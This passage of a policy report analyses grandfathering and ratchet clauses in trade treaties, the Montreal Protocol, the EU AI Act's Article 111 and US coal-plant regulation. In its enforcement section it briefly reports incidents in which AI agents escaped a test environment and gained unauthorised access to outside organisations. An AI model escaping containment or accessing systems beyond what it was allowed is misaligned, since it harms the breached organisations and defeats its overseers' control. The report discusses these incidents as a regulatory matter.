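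The exceptions don't cover outside researchers who act on their own authority. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on audits of algorithms, lists model source code, training data and performance metrics among the data that auditors can obtain under EU platform law. It also cites British regulators who want academics to take part in audits. Under the agreement with India, Britain could not simply give academics a legal right to an Indian company's code. It would have to appoint them as an assessment body or have a regulator obtain the code. An evaluator such as METR would face the same obstacle if it relied on a legal right of access instead of the company's consent.

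The chapter never mentions model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so it is less clear how the ban applies to them. A regulator could argue that weights are not source code, but a company could reply that they contain the algorithm. For a general-purpose AI model, the weights may matter more than the code, since inspectors can test a model without reading the program that trained it.

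Over time, negotiators have widened the exceptions to treaty bans on demanding source code. The CPTPP's ban covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure, but it has no general exception for regulators. The USMCA extended the ban beyond mass-market software but let regulators see code for a "specific" investigation or inspection. The UK-India agreement omits "specific", which makes routine inspections easier to defend. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for such bans in talks at the World Trade Organization to give Congress room to regulate technology companies.

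*Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures* (Ciuriak, 2025) calls the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter cutting-edge for its time but points to major advances in AI since then. Britain and India have promised to review their digital chapter within five years of its entry into force. That is better than no review, but an AI inspection method could become outdated in that time.

### How much of this concerns AI

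*Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) examines 16 trade agreements with rules relevant to AI, signed by 50 countries. It scores each agreement in five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. In each area, an agreement can earn up to five points on each of three criteria: how prominently its text treats the subject, the position of the provision, and how binding the provision is. The maximum score across all five areas is 75.

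The average was 30 points, or 40%, and the median was 53%. The average is low mostly because the average agreement covers only two and a half of the five areas, though it earns about 12 of 15 points in each area it covers. Commitments are strongest on data flows and computing facilities, and weaker and more scattered on government data and infrastructure.

The five areas do not include the safety of AI models, so the study covers little that directly concerns audits or incident reports. But the ban on local computing requirements could affect them. Suppose a government wants companies to train their largest models in domestic data centres, where its inspectors can visit. The CPTPP forbids a country to require companies to use local computing facilities as a condition of doing business there. The government would have to rely on an exception for legitimate public policy objectives and show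 that the requirement was no stricter than necessary.

The same demand would be easier to defend under RCEP, a trade agreement centred on East and South-East Asia. RCEP has a similar ban, but Khorana and Mahate point to footnotes that let the country imposing a requirement decide for itself whether it is necessary. Their index still counts the wording as an obligation, so a high commitment score doesn't guarantee a strong constraint.

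### Promises to go further

Some treaties use a benchmark that moves, as it does under a trade ratchet, but towards more demanding commitments. Under Article 4(3) of the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country's next pledge "will represent a progression beyond" its current one, so the benchmark moves with every pledge.

A moving benchmark is of little use if each country can choose how to measure it. Brazil first pledged to cut its emissions by 43% between 2005 and 2030. In 2020 it repeated the percentage but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, which raised its 2030 target from about 1.2 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Brazil returned to roughly the original target in 2023, after a change of government. An AI treaty that required each country to reduce its "high-risk" training runs by a growing percentage would give countries the same opportunity to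 weaken their targets.

Under the trade agreement between Britain and the EU, neither side may lower its labour, social, environmental or climate protection below the level of 31 December 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment between them. Senedd Research's *UK-EU Series* (2022), a guide for members of the Welsh Parliament, notes that failing to enforce a standard effectively also counts as a breach. This is especially relevant to AI, where a government could leave a law unchanged but underfund the inspectors. The agreement does not list AI rules as a protected subject, although some rules on AI in the workplace might fall under labour standards.

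The agreement also covers cases where one side tightens its rules and the other does not. If a difference in standards or subsidies has a "material impact" on trade or investment, either side may take rebalancing measures, including tariffs. Britain has no duty to copy a stricter EU environmental rule, but it might face such measures if it doesn't.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, contains no promise that its rules will stay as they are. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed in the protocol by adopting an "adjustment". They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice.

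Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, for example, added hydrofluorocarbons, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. The protocol's members have also made seven sets of adjustments.

| Adopted | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Full phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2000, instead of a 50% cut |
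| Copenhagen, November 1992 | CFC phase-out brought forward to 1996 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide by 2010 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out brought forward to 2005 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Limits on production intended for developing countries |
| Montreal, September 2007 | Phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) brought forward by about ten years |
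| Quito, November 2018 | Small allowances for remaining HCFC uses, such as servicing fire-protection equipment |

The CFC and methyl bromide dates apply to developed countries; developing countries had more time. The 2018 adjustments show that members can also use the procedure to loosen a rule when a strict deadline causes trouble.

The Montreal Protocol's record is evidence against the strongest version of the participation argument, which says that states will stay out of a treaty unless it limits how strict its later stages can be. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, even though a vote could tighten its limits. But the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay to comply. Substitutes for most CFC uses also arrived fairly quickly. An AI treaty might have none of these advantages, and a state could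 find a vote on access to its data centres much more threatening than a vote on refrigerants.

An AI treaty could still borrow the division between adjustments and amendments. If the treaty set a training compute threshold, a majority of members could vote to lower it without waiting for ratification, while a new kind of inspection would need every government's consent. Members would know which changes a majority could impose on them.

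### Who can act on a breach

How easily an AI provider can enforce a trade ratchet can depend on whether it has a subsidiary in the country bound by it. A provider with a subsidiary there can bring a claim itself under the investment chapter. It must allow six months for consultation and negotiation, bring the claim within three and a half years of learning of the breach, and give up its right to sue over the same measure in other courts, apart from some urgent requests. A provider that sells only from abroad has to persuade its own government to bring a case under the services chapter, and that government may have other priorities in its relations with the country.

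| Promise | Who can act | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP ratchet, investment | The foreign investor | Damages |
| CPTPP ratchet, services | Another member government | Loss of trade benefits |
| CPTPP standstill on express delivery | Another member government | Consultations |
| UK-EU non-regression | The other side | Expert review, then temporary trade measures |
| Paris progression | No one can bring a claim to enforce it | Reports and criticism |
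| Montreal limits | Another member, the secretariat or the country itself | Help with compliance, then loss of rights under the protocol |

An arbitration tribunal can order a government that breaches an investment ratchet to pay compensation, but cannot order it to repeal the rule. A government that badly needs a stricter AI rule can therefore keep it and compensate the foreign companies. Canada could afford the C$17 million it owed, but a large AI provider could claim far more if a rule kept its main product off the market. The threat of such a claim might stop a small country from acting.

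The Paris Agreement relies on publicity. Its compliance committee must be "non-punitive", and Brazil's weaker pledge brought criticism but no penalty under the treaty. The lack of penalties probably made it easier for countries to accept a progression clause. But it also means the clause has little force against a government that doesn't mind criticism, and the United States has left the agreement twice.

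When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for CFCs, the treaty's other members combined pressure with help. They put conditions on Russia's CFC exports, and foreign donors later paid to close its CFC factories. Production stopped at the end of 2000, almost five years late, but the limit stayed in place and Russia remained in the treaty.

Breaches of promises to companies are also easier to detect. A foreign AI provider knows at once when a new audit rule raises its costs, and it has lawyers who can compare the rule with the old one. When a government allows protection to weaken, the harm is spread over many people who may never hear of it. The agreement between Britain and the EU calls for regular joint monitoring of environmental and climate enforcement. Yet Senedd Research reports that a Welsh minister told his parliament there was "no central mechanism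 to monitor differences between EU and Welsh law". A non-regression clause for AI would need someone with the money and access to compare how well inspections work from one year to the next.

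## Existing models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts many models and systems that were on the market before its duties began. Some of these exemptions last only four months, while others have no end date. All are in Article 111, part of which EU lawmakers rewrote in July 2026. The Act makes AI developers no promise comparable to a trade ratchet, which may require a government that breaks it to compensate foreign companies.

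The Act regulates models and systems separately. The trained model behind a chatbot is a general-purpose AI model, while the chatbot that people use is an AI system. A company whose model is exempt can therefore still have obligations for its chatbot.

### The deadlines in Article 111

The July changes are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old wording beside the new. The amended article has these dates:

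| Already on the EU market | Before this cut-off date | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant change in design |
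| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Parts of the EU's large IT systems for borders, visas and police | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |

For general-purpose models, Article 111 mostly gives extra time. From August 2027, the provider of an older model will need technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" will also have to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

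Some of the relief may last beyond 2027. According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, providers of older models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where this is impossible. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that providers must disclose and justify any gaps in their information. A developer that kept poor records in 2023 may therefore never have to publish a full summary of its training data, which is a little unfair to developers that kept good records.

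The exemption for high-risk systems is much more generous. A private company that sells recruitment software before December 2027 can keep selling the same software indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties. If the software is for a public employment agency, the exemption ends in August 2030. Lawmakers did not change that date when they postponed the cut-off dates, so the grace period for public authorities shrank from four years after the cut-off to two years and eight months for the listed uses and two years for regulated products.

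The exemptions for high-risk systems and large IT systems do not apply to the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring. The July regulation added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026 for both old and new systems.

### How a later start date exempts more systems

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were late and many countries had not set up their national authorities. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. The cut-off date for the exemption moved with them, so systems launched during those sixteen months will also be permanently exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

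Suppose companies launch 100 new kinds of high-risk software a month. The 16-month delay then exempts another 1,600. If companies redesign or withdraw 3% of those still exempt each month after the cut-off, about 770 will remain exempt two years later. At 1% a month, about 1,260 will. These rates are invented, but they show that the lasting effect of the delay depends on how often companies redesign their products, and the exemption gives them a reason to do so less often.

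The change was larger for AI systems in regulated products. The date their requirements take effect moved by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but the cut-off for exempting existing systems moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, because the old Article 111 used 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system. Under the old text, a medical device with an AI safety component launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. Now it is exempt unless its design changes significantly after August 2028.

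The delay also gives companies longer to redesign old systems without losing their exemption, because Article 111 counts only significant changes made on or after the start date. A company could overhaul its 2024 recruitment software in October 2027 and still keep the exemption. Under the old text, any significant change after 2 August 2026 would have ended it.

A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles of an EU law, widens the exemption further by applying the cut-off to each "type and model" of system. A company that sells one copy of its software on 1 December 2027 can therefore sell 10,000 identical copies in 2028 without extra certification. A competitor that launches similar software on 3 December 2027 must meet every high-risk duty. This gives companies a strong reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, much as American power companies had a reason to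 keep grandfathered plants running.

The Act is less clear about how much a company may change an exempt system. According to the recital, the exemption holds "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but the article refers only to significant changes. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a small bug fix should be safe. If a company discovers bias in its recruitment software, however, retraining it might count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the AI Act would give the company a reason not to fix the bias.

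These exemptions also make breaches harder to detect. An inspector who suspects that a company has redesigned an exempt system needs to know when the company first sold it and what its design was then. If records of this exist, the company has them, but the AI Act's high-risk rules don't require it to keep them while the system is exempt.

### Three releases on 4 December 2026

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model in the EU in July 2025, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In November 2025 it releases a version it has fine-tuned for legal work, and in March 2026 it releases a successor from a new, larger training run. It sells all three through its own chatbots.

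| Duty on 4 December 2026 | July 2025 model | November 2025 version | March 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Not until 2 August 2027 | Probably not until 2 August 2027 | Yes, since release |
| Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not until 2 August 2027 | Probably not until 2 August 2027 | Yes, since release |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
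| Marking the chatbot's output as AI-generated | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on sexual images | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, since 2 December 2026 |

The July model's exemption does not extend to the chatbot built on it, which is regulated as a system. The chatbot's grace period for marking output ended two days before the date in the example. The developer does not have to mark text or pictures that were in circulation before 2 August 2026, although Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible.

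The Act's cut-off applies to the date on which a provider first makes a model available in the EU. If the developer had released the July model in the United States that month but not in Europe until September, the model would have missed the cut-off, and the developer would have had the same duties for it as for the successor.

The developer has no high-risk duties for any of the three models yet. If the developer builds recruitment software on the March successor and sells it before December 2027, the software will be exempt from those duties even though the model inside it is fully covered.

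### When a modified model counts as new

It is hard to tell whether the November version is exempt because Article 111 contains no rule on changes to exempt models. Developers fine-tune models constantly, so how changed models are treated affects far more releases than the original cut-off date does.

Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued, a month before the duties began, that every modification of an exempt model should also be exempt, regardless of who made it or how large it was. The law firm argued that there was no sensible way to separate small changes from large ones. It also pointed out that a company adapting an exempt model may be unable to write meaningful documentation, because the original developer doesn't yet have to explain how the model works. The firm warned that private parties could sue companies that adapt models, many of which are small,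 from August 2025 while the original developer was still protected.

The Commission took a narrower view two weeks later in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). These guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For the July model, a third is 10^25 FLOP. A law firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 FLOP has used about 0.3% of the original computation and has none of the duties of a model provider. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25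 FLOP would become a provider and would have to notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk, even though the original developer had until August 2027 to comply.

A company that doesn't know how much computation the original model took, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the Act's general thresholds instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Assuming, roughly, that a rented AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching that limit would cost nearly $5 million, which few small companies would spend on one modification. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the limit is 100 times lower, and reaching it would cost about $46,000. Simmons & Simmons' worry about small companies is therefore partly justified, but mainly for those that adapt small models.

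The Commission also partly answers the complaint about documentation. A company that modifies a model and becomes its provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it used. But the company could still find it difficult to meet the duties on systemic risk if the original developer had told it very little about the model.

The guidelines are more lenient when the original developer makes the change. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run and to include everything the developer later does to that model. It wrote this to explain how long duties last, so using it to decide which models are exempt is an inference. But if the November version is the same model as the July one, it seems natural for it to have the same release date and deadline.

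On that reading, the developer could keep the July model as a base and use more computation to improve it than the original training took. The result might be far more capable and still be exempt until August 2027. The one-third test would not apply, because it covers only modifications by others. A model that began below 10^25 FLOP could pass the systemic-risk threshold this way and keep its 2027 deadline.

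Under Simmons & Simmons' approach, any company could have taken a small model from 2024, added ten times the original computation and had no obligations for two years. The Commission's test prevents this, but it encourages companies to keep modifications just below one third of the original computation. It could also miss dangerous changes that need little computation, such as training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The Commission admits that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Since the test is only "indicative", the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model.

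It is uncertain how many developers will exploit these gaps. A developer with a newer model on the market already needs a copyright policy and a way to assess risks, and the guidelines let it apply one copyright policy to all its models. Extending an old model's exemption therefore saves it fairly little. A company whose models all date from before August 2025 would save more, but it would soon fall behind its competitors. The exemption ends for all these models in August 2027, so reading it too generously would do much less harm than doing the same with the exemption for high-risk systems.

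### What the EU can still tighten

Article 111 delays duties or exempts existing products from them, but it doesn't stop the EU from making those duties stricter. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a measure that adds to or amends parts of a law without the full legislative process. It can also add benchmarks to account for better algorithms or hardware. By contrast, regulators could raise the threshold in the FRONTIER Act but not lower it.

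Either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by the Commission within three months, and can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. Otherwise, the power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically.

A provider could face new duties even if the 10^25 FLOP threshold stayed where it was, because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk based on the model's capabilities or impact. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to move as models improve. The moving level can also help providers, since a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may not be in 2028, and its provider could then ask the Commission to reconsider the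 model's status.

The Commission can also add new uses to the high-risk list. Suppose it adds one in 2029. Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began, so it would not seem to protect a system for that use first sold in 2028. Unless the delegated act adding the use included a grace period, the company selling the system would have to comply with duties that didn't apply at launch.

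A voluntary code of practice describes much of how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance in some other way. A revised code could include more demanding tests without any change to the Act. The July amendment requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate and to keep monitoring it. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect.

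The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of banned practices. The bans on sexual images show that lawmakers can act quickly, since they were adopted in July 2026 and began to apply less than five months later. The regulation that added these bans also postponed the high-risk duties.

The regulation also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI companies, offer a more flexible kind of assurance. If it investigates a company over an AI system it supervises, the company can offer to change its behaviour. The AI Office can then make the commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the company some certainty, but the AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change materially.

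The new dates may change again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, since lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of making the start depend on the standards. But the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. Companies that had prepared on time gained little over those that had waited, so some will probably wait again in 2027.

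### Enforcement since August 2026

Duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine would be €300 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily cap, a single violation would have to last about a year to cost as much.

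The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of turnover, so the same developer could owe up to €700 million. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the July regulation added daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to make companies admit inspectors or obey decisions. For this developer, that would be about €1.4 million a day.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, says the office was very cooperative earlier and now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

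Several incidents over the summer gave the AI Office more questions to ask. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents.

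In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November, the office also asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, how many of those were in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

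By early December the Commission had apparently not fined a provider of a general-purpose model or ordered one to change or withdraw its model. On 2 December, when the new bans took effect, it sent requests to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images. But The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission sent them under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Four months is too short to conclude much from the lack of fines, especially as Virkkunen has said that information requests always come first and investigations may follow.

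Detection seems to be the weak point so far. A fine of €300 million deters a company much less if the regulator hears about incidents from newspapers. Virkkunen said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and they can't report incidents they haven't noticed, even if the law requires them to.

Legal experts also dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. One possible reason is Article 2's exclusion for research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, which is reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that was testing an unreleased model could rely on this exclusion. The Commission could reply that a model's life begins with its main training run, and that providers must assess risks throughout the model's life. It could also argue that the company was already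 using the model internally in work essential to its products, which the guidelines count as placing it on the market.

### Regulating the company instead

The Act exempts some old models and leaves the status of unreleased ones uncertain because its duties apply to individual models and depend on when each one reached the market. Lawmakers could instead apply the duties to companies. Any developer that spends or earns more than a certain amount would then have to manage risks, secure its models and report incidents across all its work, regardless of whether a model dated from before or after a cut-off.

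In the example, all three models would be covered on 4 December 2026. Nobody would need to decide whether the November version was a new model, and the developer would gain nothing by building on an old base. An inspector could also ask about a model that the company was still testing. Drafters of AI treaties, who have to decide how to treat existing models, would have one fewer date to negotiate.

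The FRONTIER Act is partly company-based, since its heaviest duties depend on a developer's finances as well as on computation. The AI Act already has some company-wide features. It ties fines to a company's turnover, and the AI Office can supervise a system together with the model inside it when companies in the same group developed both.

But a small company can release a dangerous model, or remove the safety training from someone else's, without coming near the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue threshold. If a large developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep using and changing the model after the developer stops supporting it. A company-based law would probably need separate rules for these models, and would then still have to define what counts as a new model. Large developers might also move risky projects into separate companies, so the law would have to treat a corporate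 group as one company.

If the rules cover old models, a developer might have to test and document a model from 2023 that few people still use, or withdraw it to avoid the work. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring less for models with few users, but it would need another threshold.

A law that regulates companies can also include grandfathering. In the bargain with the inspectors, the limit on access protected whole companies that had qualified before the cut-off date. A company-based law with the same clause could be weaker than Article 111, because it would protect every model those companies released later.

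## What grandfathering did in older industries

The EU's exemptions for existing AI systems are too new to show how companies will behave under them. American coal plants have had a similar exemption since the 1970s. Their owners could avoid the strictest federal pollution limits as long as they didn't change the plants too much. Economists have been able to study the owners' behavior in some detail because power companies report their fuel use, spending and emissions to the government.

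### How old power plants kept their exemption

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal-fired units could emit per unit of heat. In 1977 Congress also required new units to remove 70 to 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022). Owners also needed a New Source Review permit, which took an average of 496 days to get for a new coal boiler between 2002 and 2014.

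Existing plants were exempt from all this, although states could regulate them. Lawmakers expected the exemption to end as old plants closed, because they thought a plant's normal economic life was about 30 years. In 1977 Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. In 2004, large units without scrubbers still made up 62% of the country's coal capacity, according to the National Academies.

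Congress had foreseen that owners might rebuild old plants instead of replacing them. A plant therefore lost its exemption after a "modification", which the law defined as any physical or operational change that increased emissions. Read literally, this definition would cover almost any repair. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) narrowed it to changes that significantly increased emissions, and excluded "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement".

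The companies and the EPA then argued for decades about what work counted as routine. Replacing one worn steam tube is surely routine, unlike rebuilding a whole boiler. But an owner who replaces a tenth of the tubes every year has a largely new boiler after ten years without starting a project that looks like a rebuild.

The first major case concerned a Wisconsin utility that planned to overhaul several old units. In 1990 the court agreed with the EPA that the overhaul was not routine, but it rejected the agency's method of predicting the increase in emissions. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) describes the ruling as a victory for the EPA, while *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) says it strongly favoured the industry. Both descriptions are partly right. In 1992 the EPA let utilities leave out any emissions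 increase caused by growing demand for electricity.

### The lawsuits of 1999

The EPA hardly enforced the modification rule until the late 1990s. In 1998 it complained that utilities were making substantial changes without reporting them. It also wrote to boiler manufacturers, asking about every coal unit above 25 megawatts built since 1930 and any later changes to it. This was a sensible way to detect breaches because the manufacturers had records and less reason than the utilities to hide them.

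In November 1999 the Department of Justice sued seven utilities over 24 plants, and the EPA issued an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over seven more plants. By the end of 2000 the enforcement campaign covered 46 plants. Some of the alleged violations were 15 to 20 years old. The utilities said they were stunned, because they had always considered it routine to replace turbine blades and steam tubes with better ones. They faced fines of up to $27,500 a day, about $10 million a year, for each violation, but the greater threat was an order to install scrubbers or close the plant.

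The rule could also discourage useful changes. In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a design that would have used less fuel and been more reliable. An EPA official ruled this a major modification. The company eventually went ahead after agreeing not to produce more electricity than before. Under the EU AI Act, a company that finds bias in exempt recruitment software could similarly risk losing the exemption by fixing it.

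In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the EPA tried to settle the dispute by setting a cost limit. Owners could replace components without review if the new parts were identical or did the same job, cost less than 20% of the value of the whole unit, left its basic design unchanged, and kept it within its existing emission limits. An owner who spent just under that limit every year could renew an entire plant in a little over five years. A court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, but EPA (2004) reported that it had still seriously hampered the agency's enforcement cases. The agency was then pursuing cases over 97 units, where better controls could have cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 1.75 million tons a year.

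Krumholz (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Litigation as a Policy Instrument*, finds that the lawsuits brought a third of the American coal fleet under court-supervised settlements, which greatly reduced pollution. But this came more than two decades after Congress wrote the rule.

### What owners did when they expected a lawsuit

By late 1998 the industry knew the EPA was about to act, but not which plants it would choose. Keohane and colleagues used this uncertainty to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the lawsuits. They estimated each plant's risk of a lawsuit from the records of 249 coal plants with at least one unit built before 1971. The risk was higher for plants that were older, had large increases in emissions or heavy capital spending, or had large owners. The harm that each ton of a plant's pollution did to people nearby had no measurable effect on the risk.

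The economists then compared this risk of a lawsuit with monthly emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants. In the months before the lawsuits, a plant whose risk was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) emitted about 10% less sulphur dioxide. Where a lawsuit was almost certain, owners cut emissions by about a third. But the median risk was only 7%, and the average plant's emissions fell by just a few percent. After the EPA sued, emissions at the plants it named were 18% lower than before the threat began.

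Owners made the early cuts mainly by burning coal with less sulphur, and probably also by running the plants less. When Keohane and colleagues repeated the calculation with arbitrary dates for the threat, they found no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely. The cuts also seem to have lowered the risk of a lawsuit, since plants with rising emissions were much more likely to be sued.

The legal duty and the fine were the same in 1997 as in 1999. Owners responded because they thought the EPA was more likely to catch them. This means the exemption's vague boundary had protected them partly because nobody was checking whether they stayed within it.

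Bushnell and Wolfram studied whether owners neglected their plants for fear of losing the exemption in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012). They found that stricter enforcement reduced investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or emissions.

Their 2006 draft used plants that already had scrubbers as the comparison group, because their owners had already bought the most expensive equipment that New Source Review could require. Using annual records from more than 300 plants between 1988 and 2004, it estimated that owners of vulnerable plants cut capital spending by about 6% between 1998 and 2002, relative to the comparison group. That figure comes from only one version of the calculation, and several simpler versions showed no clear effect. The result for fuel was firmer, with the data ruling out even a 1% loss of efficiency. An industry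 council's claim that the policy was the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing units therefore looks exaggerated.

Keohane and colleagues found a marked drop in emissions while Bushnell and Wolfram found none, probably because they compared different plants. Keohane and colleagues looked only at the dirtiest plants and ranked them by their risk of a lawsuit. Bushnell and Wolfram grouped plants by whether they had scrubbers, so large cuts at a few high-risk plants might not have changed the average much.

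### How long exempt plants stayed open

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modelled boiler owners who decide every year whether to keep or replace each boiler. A replacement can burn coal or a cleaner fuel, but it always loses the exemption. Owners of coal boilers can also add a scrubber or buy low-sulphur coal. Heutel fitted the model to records of about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87% of which were exempt in 1985, and then changed the law in the simulation.

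| Change made in 1985 | Boilers replaced | Sulphur dioxide in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| End the exemption | 350 more in the first year | 60% lower |
| Keep the exemption, tighten rules for new boilers by 10% | Fewer at first | 10% lower |
| Keep the exemption, loosen rules for new boilers by 10% | About 50 more in the first year | 4% higher |

Tighter rules for new boilers made the exemption more valuable, so owners kept their old boilers longer. Emissions still fell, because most of the new boilers they didn't build would have burned coal. The 60% figure is uncertain because ending the exemption would have been a far larger change than any in the data. Heutel also couldn't tell why some boilers aged 15 to 25 were exempt and others weren't. If owners with the highest clean-up costs had lobbied for exemptions, his estimate of the rule's effect would be too high.

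*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), which has the newest estimate, finds that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. This implies that roughly 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year, instead of 4%. If those rates stayed constant, 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 without the exemption.

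They put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. Their 2022 draft had said up to $65 billion, so the estimate seems very sensitive to the assumptions. The estimated effect on retirement changed less, from 1.5 to 2.4 points. One of the four authors, Richard Revesz, had long criticised the exemption, including in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016).

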